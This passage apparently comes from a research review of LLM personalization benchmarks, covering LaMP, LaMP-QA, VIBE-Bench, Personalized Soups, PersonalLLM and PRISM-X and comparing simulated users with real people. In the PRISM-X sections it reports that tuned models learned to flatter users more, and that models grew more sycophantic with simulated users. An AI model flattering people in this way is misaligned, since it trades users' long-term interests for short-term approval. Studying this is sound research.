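Word overlap is doubtful even as a measure of style. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) had a strong general-purpose model read users' histories and rate candidate headlines for LaMP from 1 to 10. Its ratings barely correlated with ROUGE (0.099). The paper interprets this as the model failing to recognise individual style. It could equally mean that ROUGE doesn't measure something the model detects, and we can't tell which without the journalists' own verdicts.

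Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, used a measure from authorship research, based on a model trained to recognise whether texts have the same author. On a collection of blogs, texts by the same person averaged 0.756 and texts by two different people averaged 0.626. Sawant then had a language model imitate 50 of the bloggers using four methods, one of them a control with no information about the author's style. All four scored between 0.484 and 0.508, so the imitations were less like their targets' writing than another human's writing was.

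Sawant argues that the measure does not simply penalise machine-written text, because it could still match each imitation to the blogger it was aimed at. The imitations seem to have moved towards their targets' styles while keeping a strong style of the model's own.

A model judge gave very different results. It checked each text for traits it had extracted from the blogger's writing, and it favoured a method that first summarised the author's style. Text from that method matched 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' real posts matched 43%. Because the judge rated imitations above the real posts, it was probably measuring how well a text fits a description of the author's writing, not whether the author wrote it. The test used blog posts rather than LaMP tasks, but LaMP's users are also real writers, and its scores have no comparable reference points.

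### LaMP-QA: what the person asking needs

*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) addresses the mismatch between imitation and answering questions. It uses questions from StackExchange, a group of websites where people post a short question as a title and explain it in the text below. The model receives only the title and the person's earlier posts. The explanation is hidden from the model and used to score its answer.

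A question titled "Should I take out a loan for my sister's wedding?" might have hidden text that mentions two overdue credit cards and parents who expect a contribution. In LaMP-QA, a model turns such details into a list of aspects that a good answer should cover. A model judge then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each aspect. The final score is the average divided by two, so it runs from 0 to 1. An earlier post about credit card debt could help the model being tested anticipate one of these aspects.

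To build the benchmark, Salemi and Zamani had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro remove purely factual questions and those with too little explanation, which left 2,830 test questions about arts, lifestyle and society. A smaller model filtered the training data. Human annotators rated the extracted aspects 4.9 out of 5 for how well they matched the explanations.

The new assumption is that users want an answer to cover what they said they needed. For questions, this is much more plausible than assuming they want what they would have written themselves, and it brings differences in users' contexts into the test. It still doesn't capture values well, because the score rewards an answer for covering an aspect, whichever side it takes. If the wedding question yields the aspect "obligations to family", an answer could get full marks whether it tells the user to honour them or to ignore them.

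The results are also more modest than the advertised gain of up to 39%.

| Average score | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.327 | 0.416 | 0.468 |
| A random user's history | 0.281 | 0.347 | 0.374 |
| The asker's own history | 0.400 | 0.428 | 0.471 |
| Own history and a trained planner | 0.457 | 0.453 | 0.534 |

The 39% figure refers to Gemma with a planner, a separate model that predicts, before the answer is written, which aspects the asker will care about. For GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three, the asker's history alone makes almost no difference. The planner helps considerably, but it was trained on thousands of other people's questions, so some of its benefit may come from predicting what people generally want covered. Answers written with the planner improved when more of the asker's posts were included, which suggests that the history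 also helps.

Salemi and Zamani cite the poor results with a random user's history as evidence that the profiles are personal. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because posts about unrelated subjects can worsen a model's results no matter who wrote them. A fairer comparison would use another person's posts about the same subject, as Liu and colleagues' method does.

Annotators rather than the original askers judged the quality of the scoring. When they chose between two answers, the automatic scores agreed with them 73% of the time. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that the asker would be the most reliable judge and that people may leave out needs they are unaware of. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026).

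### VIBE-Bench: when the history doesn't mention the preference

LaMP and LaMP-QA both reward systems for finding the relevant part of a person's past. In *VIBE-Bench*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) question whether the past contains such a part. They use the term *preference retrievability* for the usual assumption that a system can find the preference it needs in earlier material about a similar subject. But a person who has only talked about work and sport may ask for help with a painful argument. The system would then have to infer what might help from more general facts about the person.

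To test this, Jiang and colleagues return to synthetic personas, creating 3,504 of them. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini wrote the events and conversations in the personas' histories. In the main task, the model must infer a user's personality from these conversations, choose a suitable way of coping with a distressing event, and write a supportive reply. A second task asks whether a user's job matches their free-time interests, which is more about classification than about what the user wants.

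| How the model used the history | Correct coping strategy, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 21.5% |
| Entire history in the prompt | 18.4% |
| Summary of the history in the prompt | 24.2% |
| Training on the benchmark's examples | 18.0% |

Neither more history nor training helped. Even when Jiang and colleagues stated the personality outright, accuracy after training rose only to about 21 or 22%, so failing to recognise the personalities wasn't the whole problem. When they instead stated the preferred strategy in the history, accuracy was 100%. The models could find a stated preference but could not learn to infer one from a personality.

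The rule itself is open to question, however. Jiang and colleagues based it on psychological research that links personality traits to coping strategies across many people, and GPT-5-mini chose a strategy from those the rule allowed. Even if extraverts tend to cope in a certain way, a particular extravert may not want advice to do so. The paper's limitations section describes these links as weak starting assumptions that should give way to anything the user says. But the benchmark uses them to determine the right answer, so VIBE-Bench replaces LaMP's assumption with the assumption that users want what suits people with their personality.

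After training, the models' replies overlapped much more with the reference replies, and their score on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, rose from 3.1 to 9.1. But the models chose the right strategy slightly less often. Judged by a measure like LaMP's ROUGE, they would have appeared to improve.

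## How the benchmarks fix the amount of disagreement and consistency

Anyone who constructs users also determines how often they disagree with each other and how consistently each one repeats a choice. Both limit what personalization can achieve.

Dong and colleagues compared Personalized Soups and PersonalLLM with a set of human judgements on disagreement and consistency, then ran eight methods on all three datasets. The human data come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for which hired labellers chose between short summaries of Reddit posts. Dong and colleagues used the five people who had labelled the most. For the other two datasets, the users were the six instructions in Personalized Soups and eight of PersonalLLM's reward models, each used on its own.

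### Five measures

A pair of responses judged by several users shows *any disagreement* if at least one user differs from the others, and *strong disagreement* if at least 30% of the users go against the majority. A user's *agreement with the majority* is how often that user chooses the response most users chose. *Consistency* is how often a user would make the same choice again. *Room for personalization* is the gap between a pooled model's performance and the users' consistency.

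| | Personalized Soups | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 instructions | 8 reward models | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs with strong disagreement | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Agreement with the majority, lowest to highest user | 0.51–0.59 | 0.33–0.93 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Consistency | 1, by construction | 1, by construction | Unknown |

The percentages depend partly on the number of users. If every user independently departed from the usual choice on 10% of pairs, at least one of five users would do so on 41% of pairs, and at least one of eight on 57%. Strong disagreement requires two dissenters when there are five or six users and three when there are eight.

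One user also accounts for much of PersonalLLM's 87%. This user is a reward model that agrees with the majority only 33% of the time, so it would create disagreement on about two thirds of the pairs even if the other seven users always agreed. Much of the disagreement in PersonalLLM consists of one or two users differing from the rest, and serious splits are rarer than among the five people.

The low disagreement on the Reddit summaries is partly by design too. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers trained labellers on shared examples, explained which summaries they themselves had chosen and why, and kept the labellers who agreed with them often enough. Labellers could discuss difficult cases in a chat room. The instructions also ranked accuracy above concision and style. These steps make sense when the goal is a single standard of quality, but they probably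 removed some differences in taste.

Some of the remaining disagreement is probably error. The researchers themselves agreed on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% when they discussed the cases. Some may have given in, but a conversation wouldn't usually remove a difference in taste. None of the five measures separates error from taste, or a difference in style from a difference in values. Ana and Ben would count as agreeing because they choose the same wedding answer, even though their reasons differ.

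### Three votes against three

The disagreement and consistency figures for Personalized Soups follow almost entirely from its instructions. Of two answers about sarcoidosis, one might be simple, long and friendly, and the other technical, short and unfriendly.

| Opposed users | Vote for the first answer | Vote for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary and expert | Elementary | Expert |
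| Informative and concise | Informative | Concise |
| Friendly and unfriendly | Friendly | Unfriendly |

The vote is 3–3. If the first answer were the shorter one, the informative and concise users would swap sides, but the vote would stay tied. As long as opposites always disagree, each of the three opposing pairs of users gives one vote to each answer, so neither answer can ever win a majority.

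A pooled model must predict the same preference for all six users. Since they split three to three on every pair, it scores exactly 50% however much data it has. Qualities that all six would value don't affect the split, so three users would still prefer an answer that described the wrong disease.

The results come close to this prediction. Dong and colleagues' pooled model scored 49% after training on 50,000 samples. The users' agreement with the majority is slightly above the predicted 0.50, so opposites must sometimes have agreed, which turns a 3–3 vote into 4–2.

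Dong and colleagues suggest that such low agreement could reflect conflict or noise, but independent noise would produce higher agreement. Six people tossing coins over the same comparisons would agree with the majority 66% of the time on average, because each person's own vote helps to form the majority. The users in Personalized Soups agree less than that because each has a counterpart with opposite preferences. The same calculation gives 69% for five people tossing coins, so the Reddit labellers' agreement of 81% to 87% is closer to chance than it looks.

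### How often people repeat a choice

PersonalLLM's users are perfectly consistent because their choices contain no noise. For Personalized Soups, a consistency of 1 is slightly too high, since GPT-4 decided one comparison in four and might have produced a different choice on a second run.

The Reddit labels include no repeated judgements, so Dong and colleagues can't measure human consistency directly. They assume it is probably no higher than 0.9, based on survey research, where a reliability coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, should ideally be between 0.7 and 0.9. Alpha doesn't measure how often people repeat a choice, so 0.9 is only a rough guess. They also note that people are less consistent when they have no strong views or when two responses barely differ.

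*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) later reported a much lower figure. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant and the other didn't. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

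Ten people are a small sample, and trained labellers comparing summaries may be more consistent, but the result makes 0.9 look optimistic for ordinary users. The researchers responded by using only the clear preferences to train and test their reward model. This gave them cleaner data, but such selection can also raise the consistency of a benchmark of real people.

If a person's self-consistency is 68%, the best possible model can predict their choices between 68% and 80% of the time, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs. If the person chooses one answer in every pair with probability 0.8, two separate judgements of the same pair agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always predicts the likelier answer is right 80% of the time. If the person instead has firm preferences on some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, no model can be right more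 than 68% of the time. For a self-consistency of 90%, the range is 90% to about 95%.

Perfectly consistent users can also lead a method to absurd results. In one experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the choices of ten Reddit labellers with invented ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a choice made with complete certainty implies an infinite gap in score, so the ideal summary for those three users is empty. The personalized model gave them empty summaries, although there were none in its training data. Li and colleagues count this as correct behaviour, and for those labels it is, but a real person who likes short summaries would want some text.

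### Room for personalization

A pooled model can at best predict the majority's choice on every pair. Personalization can therefore improve accuracy for each user by at most the user's consistency minus their agreement with the majority.

Personalization can raise accuracy by at most about 50 points on Personalized Soups, where consistency is 1 and the pooled model can't do better than about 0.5. On the Reddit summaries, where consistency is 0.9, the maximum gain is 3 to 9 points (0.9 − 0.87 and 0.9 − 0.81). In PersonalLLM it ranges from 7 points for the user closest to the majority to 67 for the user furthest from it. A method that removed every error personalization can remove would therefore gain several times more on Personalized Soups than on the human data.

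The estimate for the summaries, however, depends heavily on the labellers' consistency, which nobody measured. With a consistency of 0.68, the subtraction would give a negative number. That would not prove that personalization is useless, because the 0.68 comes from a different task and each labeller's own vote inflates the agreement with the majority.

Actual pooled models also fall well short of the ideal one. The one that Dong and colleagues trained on the Reddit summaries reached 64%, roughly 20 points below the labellers' agreement with the majority. Most of the possible improvement there would come from better predicting what most people prefer, and little from telling the five labellers apart.

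Li and colleagues' invented labels show how strongly the choice of users affects the measured benefit. When the ten labellers had fixed preferences about length, personalization raised accuracy from 59% to 91%. For the three who preferred short summaries, accuracy rose from 25% to 94%. Dong and colleagues tested a closely related method by the same researchers on real labels for Reddit summaries, where it scored 68% and the pooled model scored 64%. The models and labellers differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap between gains of 32 and 4 points is too large for those differences alone to explain.

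### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues built most of the methods on LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. The table gives the percentage of preferences each method predicted correctly when trained on the most data.

| Method | What it does with the user's choices | Personalized Soups | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | Ignores them | 51 | 62 | 65 |
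| Retrieval | Puts three similar past choices in the prompt | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| Pooled model | Trains on everyone's together | 49 | 74 | 64 |
| Conditional model | Adds a user number to the prompt | 50 | 72 | 61 |
| Variational preference learning | Infers a hidden profile from them | 62 | 74 | 64 |
| Group preference optimization (GPO) | Learns across users how to predict from a few examples | 51 | 81 | 59 |
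| Individual reward models | Trains a separate model for each user | 80 | 86 | 62 |
| Personalized reward model | Learns a shared part and a part for each user | 86 | 88 | 68 |

Li and colleagues' personalized reward model scores highest on every dataset. The 36% difference between methods that the paper highlights is consistent with this model's lead over the conditional model on Personalized Soups (86% against 50%). The model leads individual reward models by 6 points on Personalized Soups and on the summaries, but by only 2 on PersonalLLM.

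Dong and colleagues report that the gains from personalization closely follow the room for personalization. The personalized reward model beats the pooled model by 37 points on Personalized Soups, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on the summaries. Three datasets are weak evidence, and the relationship is partly arithmetic, because more disagreement lowers the pooled model's score, which increases both the room for personalization and the likely gain.

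Below first place, the ranking depends heavily on the dataset. Individual reward models come second on both synthetic datasets, but on the summaries they do worse than the pooled model and even the existing reward model, which was not trained on these labels. GPO is third on PersonalLLM, near chance on Personalized Soups and second to last on the summaries. Someone who used PersonalLLM to choose between individual models and GPO would be considering two methods that both do worse than the pooled model on the human data. However, the differences on the summaries are often only a few points, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

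The amount of training data also changes how the methods rank. With 1,000 training samples from Personalized Soups, individual models score 74% and the personalized reward model scores 55%. A likely reason is that the personalized reward model uses part of its training to learn what users have in common, and these users have almost nothing in common. With 10,000 samples, it scores 83% and the individual models score 79%.

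Averages can also hide poor accuracy for a single user. The pooled model predicts the preferences of PersonalLLM's most unusual user correctly 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The personalized reward model has the best average but reaches only 57% for this user, compared with 71% for the individual model and 81% for GPO.

GPO also does well with new users on PersonalLLM. It reaches 83% after 30 choices from a user and 85% after 100, as high as individual models trained on the full data. Dong and colleagues report this test only for PersonalLLM, and GPO's poor score on the summaries is a reason to doubt that it would adapt to real people as quickly.

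Results on the same benchmark can differ depending on how researchers form the pairs. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method on PersonalLLM with 2,000 mixed users. Its pooled model scored between 90% and 95%, compared with 74% for Dong and colleagues' pooled model, and beat four of the five personalized methods on average. Variational preference learning had tied with the pooled model in Dong and colleagues' study, but here it trailed by about 3 to 4 points.

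Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of responses. Lee and colleagues paired each user's favourite of the eight responses with the least favourite, and a response that comes last for one user is often poor by everyone's standards. So the amount of disagreement doesn't depend only on the parameter α, which controls how far users' weights differ. Even at α = 0.001, where nearly every user puts almost all their weight on a single reward model, the pooled model was right 90% of the time.

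On human data, the new method's lead was smaller. It beat the pooled model by 1.7 points on PRISM (61.8% against 60.1%) and by 2 points in one of two tests on the Reddit summaries. Using an underlying model 13 times larger added only 0.7 points on PRISM, so limited model capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle there.

### A tax on personalization, or on the labels?

Dong and colleagues also tested whether training on personal preferences damages a reward model's general abilities. They took a model that scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning in RewardBench, trained it further on each dataset and tested it again. They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, and call this loss a "personalization tax".

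The detailed scores suggest a different explanation. On Personalized Soups, individual models fell to 82% on safety and 77% on reasoning. The pooled model, which doesn't personalize, fell further, to 70% and 58%. It also lost more than the individual models on PersonalLLM. On the Reddit summaries, the individual models lost nothing.

The damage therefore seems to come mostly from the labels. The labels in Personalized Soups favor unfriendly and expert-only answers whether or not they are safe or correct. Training on all six users at once adds contradictory labels, and the pooled model learns nothing from these, since it still predicts only about half of them. Training on real users' preferences could carry a similar risk, but we can't estimate it from the amount of damage on Personalized Soups.

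### Exaggeration as a stress test

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are more nuanced and depend more on context than those in the two synthetic datasets. They defend the datasets on the grounds that controlled data show clearly how a dataset's properties affect each method. Like Zollo and colleagues' comparison with ImageNet, this defence doesn't depend on the users being lifelike. That matters because Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users matched people on coarse rankings but fell well below human self-consistency on individual judgements.

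Personalized Soups supports some conclusions as a stress test. Its users are opposed and almost perfectly consistent, so a method that knows which user it is serving and has thousands of labels should do much better than 50%. The conditional model's failure therefore shows a real weakness, at least in the version that Dong and colleagues trained. A high score is evidence that a method can learn opposite preferences from labels without averaging them.

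A high score doesn't show how much real users would benefit, because whoever wrote the instructions also set the size of the possible gain. It is also weak evidence that one method is better than another for people who mostly agree. A low score calls for some caution too, because many methods need less data by learning what users have in common, which is sensible for real people but of little use with six users whose preferences cancel out.

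A benchmark with simulated users is more useful when researchers vary how much those users differ. Lee and colleagues did this with PersonalLLM by changing α, and their method's lead over the pooled model grew from 1.9 points with the most similar users to 4.9 with the most different. This gives some idea of when the method's extra complexity is worthwhile, but how much real users differ still has to be measured.

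Researchers could vary consistency just as easily. Flipping a random 20% of the labels in Personalized Soups would make its users repeat their choices 68% of the time, the same rate as the ten returning ChatGPT users. A perfect personalized model would then score 80%, and the pooled model would stay at about 50%. The largest possible gain from personalization would fall from 50 points to 30, even though the users' preferences stayed the same.

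## Simulated users compared with the people they stand for

PRISM-X compared simulated users' choices with those of the people they stood for, which PERSONA's human check had not done. In September 2025, about two years after the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues invited its participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries returned. Each compared four language models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then simulated the same participants in a matched experiment.

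### Four models, judged blind

The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open chatbot from Meta, and was given no information about the participant. The pooled model was the same chatbot after further training on everyone's PRISM preferences. The individually tuned model had similar training but also learned a short string of numbers for each participant, which goes in front of the prompt in place of ten word fragments. Li and colleagues had tested this method on Personalized Soups. The prompted model was an ordinary Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a profile of the participant in its instructions. The profile contained demographics, either alone or with GPT-4o's summary of the participant's PRISM data.

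Each participant completed four rounds: one on any topic, one on something important to them, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message and picked the best of four replies. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

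| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with base | Weekly payment compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model, but individual tuning scored only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than pooled tuning, with an uncertainty range of about 0.1 to 2.8 points. The two did not differ significantly in the final rankings.

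On Personalized Soups, the same method beat a pooled model about 91% of the time. With real people, it would win about 53% of direct comparisons, judging by the odds for the first reply. Part of this drop is probably due to having less data, since each synthetic user supplied thousands of comparisons and the average PRISM participant gave only about 46 ratings. But the synthetic users' preferences were also fixed and directly opposed to one another.

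Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason for the small gap. A pooled model can learn which answers suit which prompts, and different people tend to write different prompts. If participants returned to the topics they had raised two years earlier, the pooled model may already have fitted them fairly well without being given their identities.

The prompted model did worse than the base model, which had no personalization, but differences in reply length and model size explain much of the gap. The prompted model's first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the tuned models. At equal length, people chose it about as often as the base model. Its 70-billion-parameter versions also scored 6 points lower than its 8-billion-parameter versions, which are the fairer match for the base model. If each size served half the participants, the smaller versions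 scored less than a point below the base model.

### Tastes that most participants shared

To see what people had rewarded, Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits: specificity (concrete, tailored content), sycophancy (flattery and too much agreement), relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool), and opinionatedness (taking clear positions).

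Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57. With length held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Opinionatedness made no difference on average.

Tuning raised all three rewarded traits, so the models learned to flatter people more as well as to be more specific. Kirk and colleagues worry that people enjoy these habits in a short test but may suffer from them over months of use.

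These results mostly describe shared tastes. The analysis estimates one effect for all participants, so it can show that people generally like specific answers, but not that some participants like them more than others. It also does not classify the differences between users as style, context or values. Specificity mixes style and context, because a concrete answer may be better written or may fit the person's circumstances better.

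The result for opinionatedness is compatible with strong value differences among participants. Suppose half of them want to hear that siblings owe each other help with a wedding, and half want to hear that they don't. Each half would rate a firm answer higher if it took their side and lower if it took the other. The opinionatedness score doesn't record which side an answer takes, so the average effect of firmness could be zero.

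### GPT-4o in the participants' place

For the simulation, GPT-4o received each participant's demographics, their description of their own values and the instructions they had written in 2023 for an ideal AI system. Most participants (92%) agreed that those instructions still represented their preferences.

In the easier version of the simulation, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the harder version, it held its own conversations on the same theme before ranking them. Kirk and colleagues compared its rankings with the human ones in 1,855 rounds.

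The overall strength of each model, estimated from simulated rankings, correlated closely with the human estimate, at 0.99 in the easier version and 0.98 in the harder one. But each correlation is based on only four models. The easier version also put the pooled model ahead of the individually tuned one, the opposite of the human result, and this is the only comparison that isolates the benefit of individual tuning.

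For individual rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time:

> τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four models make six pairs. Suppose a participant ranks them A, B, C, D and the simulator ranks them B, C, A, D. The rankings disagree about A and B and about A and C, but agree on the other four pairs, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones score −1, and random ones average 0. An average τ can therefore be converted into the average share of pairs on which two rankings agree.

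| | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The last row is human self-consistency. Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave in the same round. Agreement was 68% for the ten returning ChatGPT users. It would probably be lower after a delay, since this comparison doesn't test whether people repeat a choice later. If 68% is roughly the ceiling, 61% would look less bad, though the two tasks are too different for a close comparison.

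People's preferences also depended on how they were measured. Ratings and willingness to pay gave the same favourite 72.3% of the time. Behaviour, such as which model a participant wrote to first or how much they wrote, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. A simulator could therefore predict the rankings perfectly and still be wrong about how people behave.

The table lacks a useful baseline, a single ranking for everybody. The reported odds imply that participants put the individually tuned model first about 33% of the time, the pooled model 31%, the base model 20% and the prompted model 16%. Predicting that order for every participant would identify the favourite in about 33% of rounds. It would also score a τ of about 0.22 under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to rankings.

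This calculation is rough, and it slightly favours the fixed ranking, which comes from the same answers it has to predict. Still, the fixed ranking uses no information about the participant and does about as well on τ as GPT-4o did with a profile and four real conversations. GPT-4o named the favourite more often than the fixed ranking would, so it had probably picked up something individual, but this may have come from the participant's replies in the transcripts rather than the profile. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4o held its own conversations.

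### A bias that cancels out in the average

GPT-4o's rankings depended heavily on the order in which the models were presented. The order was random, so if it had no effect, the top-ranked model should have appeared in each position 25% of the time.

| Ranked best | Shown first | Shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
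| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

The instructions had explicitly told GPT-4o not to let the order influence its ranking.

This bias toward the first response helps explain how a simulator can rank models accurately but still mispredict individual people's choices. Because the order was random, each model came first about equally often, and the bias mostly cancelled out over 1,855 rounds, but it could easily decide the winner of a single round. Randomizing the order is therefore enough for a leaderboard of models, but personalization depends on individual choices, where the bias remains as noise. A benchmark could reduce that noise by having the simulator rank the same responses several times in different orders.

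### What simulated users talk about

In the harder version, GPT-4o also wrote the user's side of the conversation. GPT-5.4 scored these messages and the participants' own on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | Participants | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Sycophancy towards the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal beliefs and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
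| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |

The models under test were more sycophantic, more specific and much more opinionated with simulated users than with participants. When a participant became more flattering, the model tended to become more flattering in its next reply, but it became less flattering when a simulated user did the same. A developer who relied on simulated users to check for mutual flattery could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

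The simulated users were also much more alike than the real people. Kirk and colleagues measured how far apart different users' messages were in meaning, and the simulated users' messages were closer together on every theme. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most.

Simulated users also favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only humans raised some topics, including abortion, Israel–Palestine and immigration to the UK. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages models from raising politically sensitive subjects. GPT-4o also couldn't bring up events from after its training data ended.

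A benchmark meant to show value differences has a serious problem if its simulated users don't raise topics where those values matter. A profile may describe a firm opponent of abortion, but if the simulated user asks about remote work, that conviction has little chance to influence a choice. The data would then suggest that users differ mostly in style, because of the topics the simulator chose. Benchmarks in which simulated users write their own prompts are open to this particular problem, but PERSONA avoids it because its prompts come from real PRISM participants.

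This narrowing appeared in what simulated users wrote, which doesn't directly show that their preferences were narrower too. Given the participants' real conversations, GPT-4o predicted rankings about as well for controversial topics as for others. That is only mildly reassuring, because people ranked whole models, and length and specificity influenced those rankings whatever the topic.

### Demographics as destiny

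The fixed ranking suggests a general test for simulated users: whether they predict a person better than a trivial rule does. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, ran this test on survey answers. Their trivial rule was a lookup table of the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. They built it from half the respondents and tested it on the other half. Four models, two from Anthropic and two from Meta, received the same demographics for each person and answered as that person.

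| Correct answers for individuals | Lookup table | The four models |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (10 questions, United States) | 58.9% | 49.6–58.9% |
| World Values Survey (16 questions, 63 countries) | 38.8% | 17.0–27.7% |

The best model only tied with the lookup table on the American questions, where logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the questions about values across countries, every model did much worse than the table. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the conclusion. Yet when the researchers asked the models for the probability of each answer, the overall distribution came close to the real American one. PRISM-X also found a good average alongside poor individual predictions.

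The models also exaggerated how far identity determines opinion. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated how much of the variation in answers each demographic attribute explained. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models. More capable models were no better, and often worse.

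This can be true even though simulated users are too alike. The share of variation that a group explains is the variation between groups divided by the total variation. If the variation is 1 between groups and 9 within them, the group explains 10%. If a model keeps the group averages but cuts the variation within groups to 0.5, members of each group, such as liberals or conservatives, become too alike, and the group explains 67%. The models in this study also widened the gaps between groups, typically by a factor of two to four.

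On a benchmark with users like these, a method could score well by guessing a user's politics and answering accordingly. The retired manager in PERSONA is a liberal Democrat, and a simulator may base her answers on that alone, even on questions where real liberal Democrats disagree. Her individual convictions would then affect her answers less than a real person's do, and demographic profiles would look more useful than they are.

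*When Synthetic Users Fail* covers only demographic prompts, and choosing a survey answer differs from choosing between two responses. More detail in the profile may help, but the evidence is mixed. PRISM-X supplied participants' own accounts of their values and still got weak predictions. In tests on design choices, *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that detailed personas produced preferences remarkably similar to those of personas with no features, and that the added detail brought no systematic improvement. The models also missed why people preferred one piece of advertising copy to another with the same message, so simulators struggle with style as well as values.

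In other settings, the persona text has a large effect. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked simulated pharmacists, molecular specialists and other experts what they would check first in a patient's record. The association between profession and choice, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.928 with the persona descriptions and 0.063 without them. The descriptions clearly drove the choices, so much that profession almost determined the answer. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether real specialists' choices follow their profession this closely. Zhu and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses to test on people.

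### Simulators built from records of real people

The most encouraging results come from tutoring and writing. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked through maths problems or wrote documents with nine language models. GPT-4o then played the user, and a model judge rated the assistants. The study compared these ratings with the human ones using Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings match exactly.

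| | Tutoring | Writing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator without a detailed profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulator with a detailed profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The profiles described what the user knew, what kind of document they wanted and how they wrote. For tutoring, the most useful information was how the person interacted, such as whether they asked for clarification. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

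The study provides limited evidence about individuals for two reasons. First, the correlations cover 27 groups of conversations, such as all those with one model at one level of difficulty, so considerable differences between people largely average out. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time. Second, GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then had to re-enact. A benchmark would need to build the profile from earlier conversations and test it on a later one.

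*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that design. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, with 22 kinds of action, including likes, searches, purchases and messages to customer service. A model receives a user's profile and history and predicts what the user does next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 44.55 overall. Extending the history beyond about 32,000 tokens didn't reliably help.

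Models systematically overestimated how often people act, made different users too similar, and made dissatisfied customers too polite. The researchers call this convergence on a "positive average person". Watching videos and shopping are very different from comparing chatbot answers, but these simulated users resemble the agreeable, uniform ones in PRISM-X. This pattern would matter for preference data, because a simulated user who is rarely dissatisfied gives little information about what to avoid.

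OmniBehavior also reports how much users' topics changed from one day to the next, on a scale from 0 (same topics) to 1 (no overlap). The figure was 0.63 for real users and 0.17 in LoCoMo, a dataset of synthetic conversations. Video feeds jump between topics more than conversations do, so simulation can't explain the whole gap, but the gap fits the concern that constructed users are too consistent.

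### Would a better simulator close the gap?

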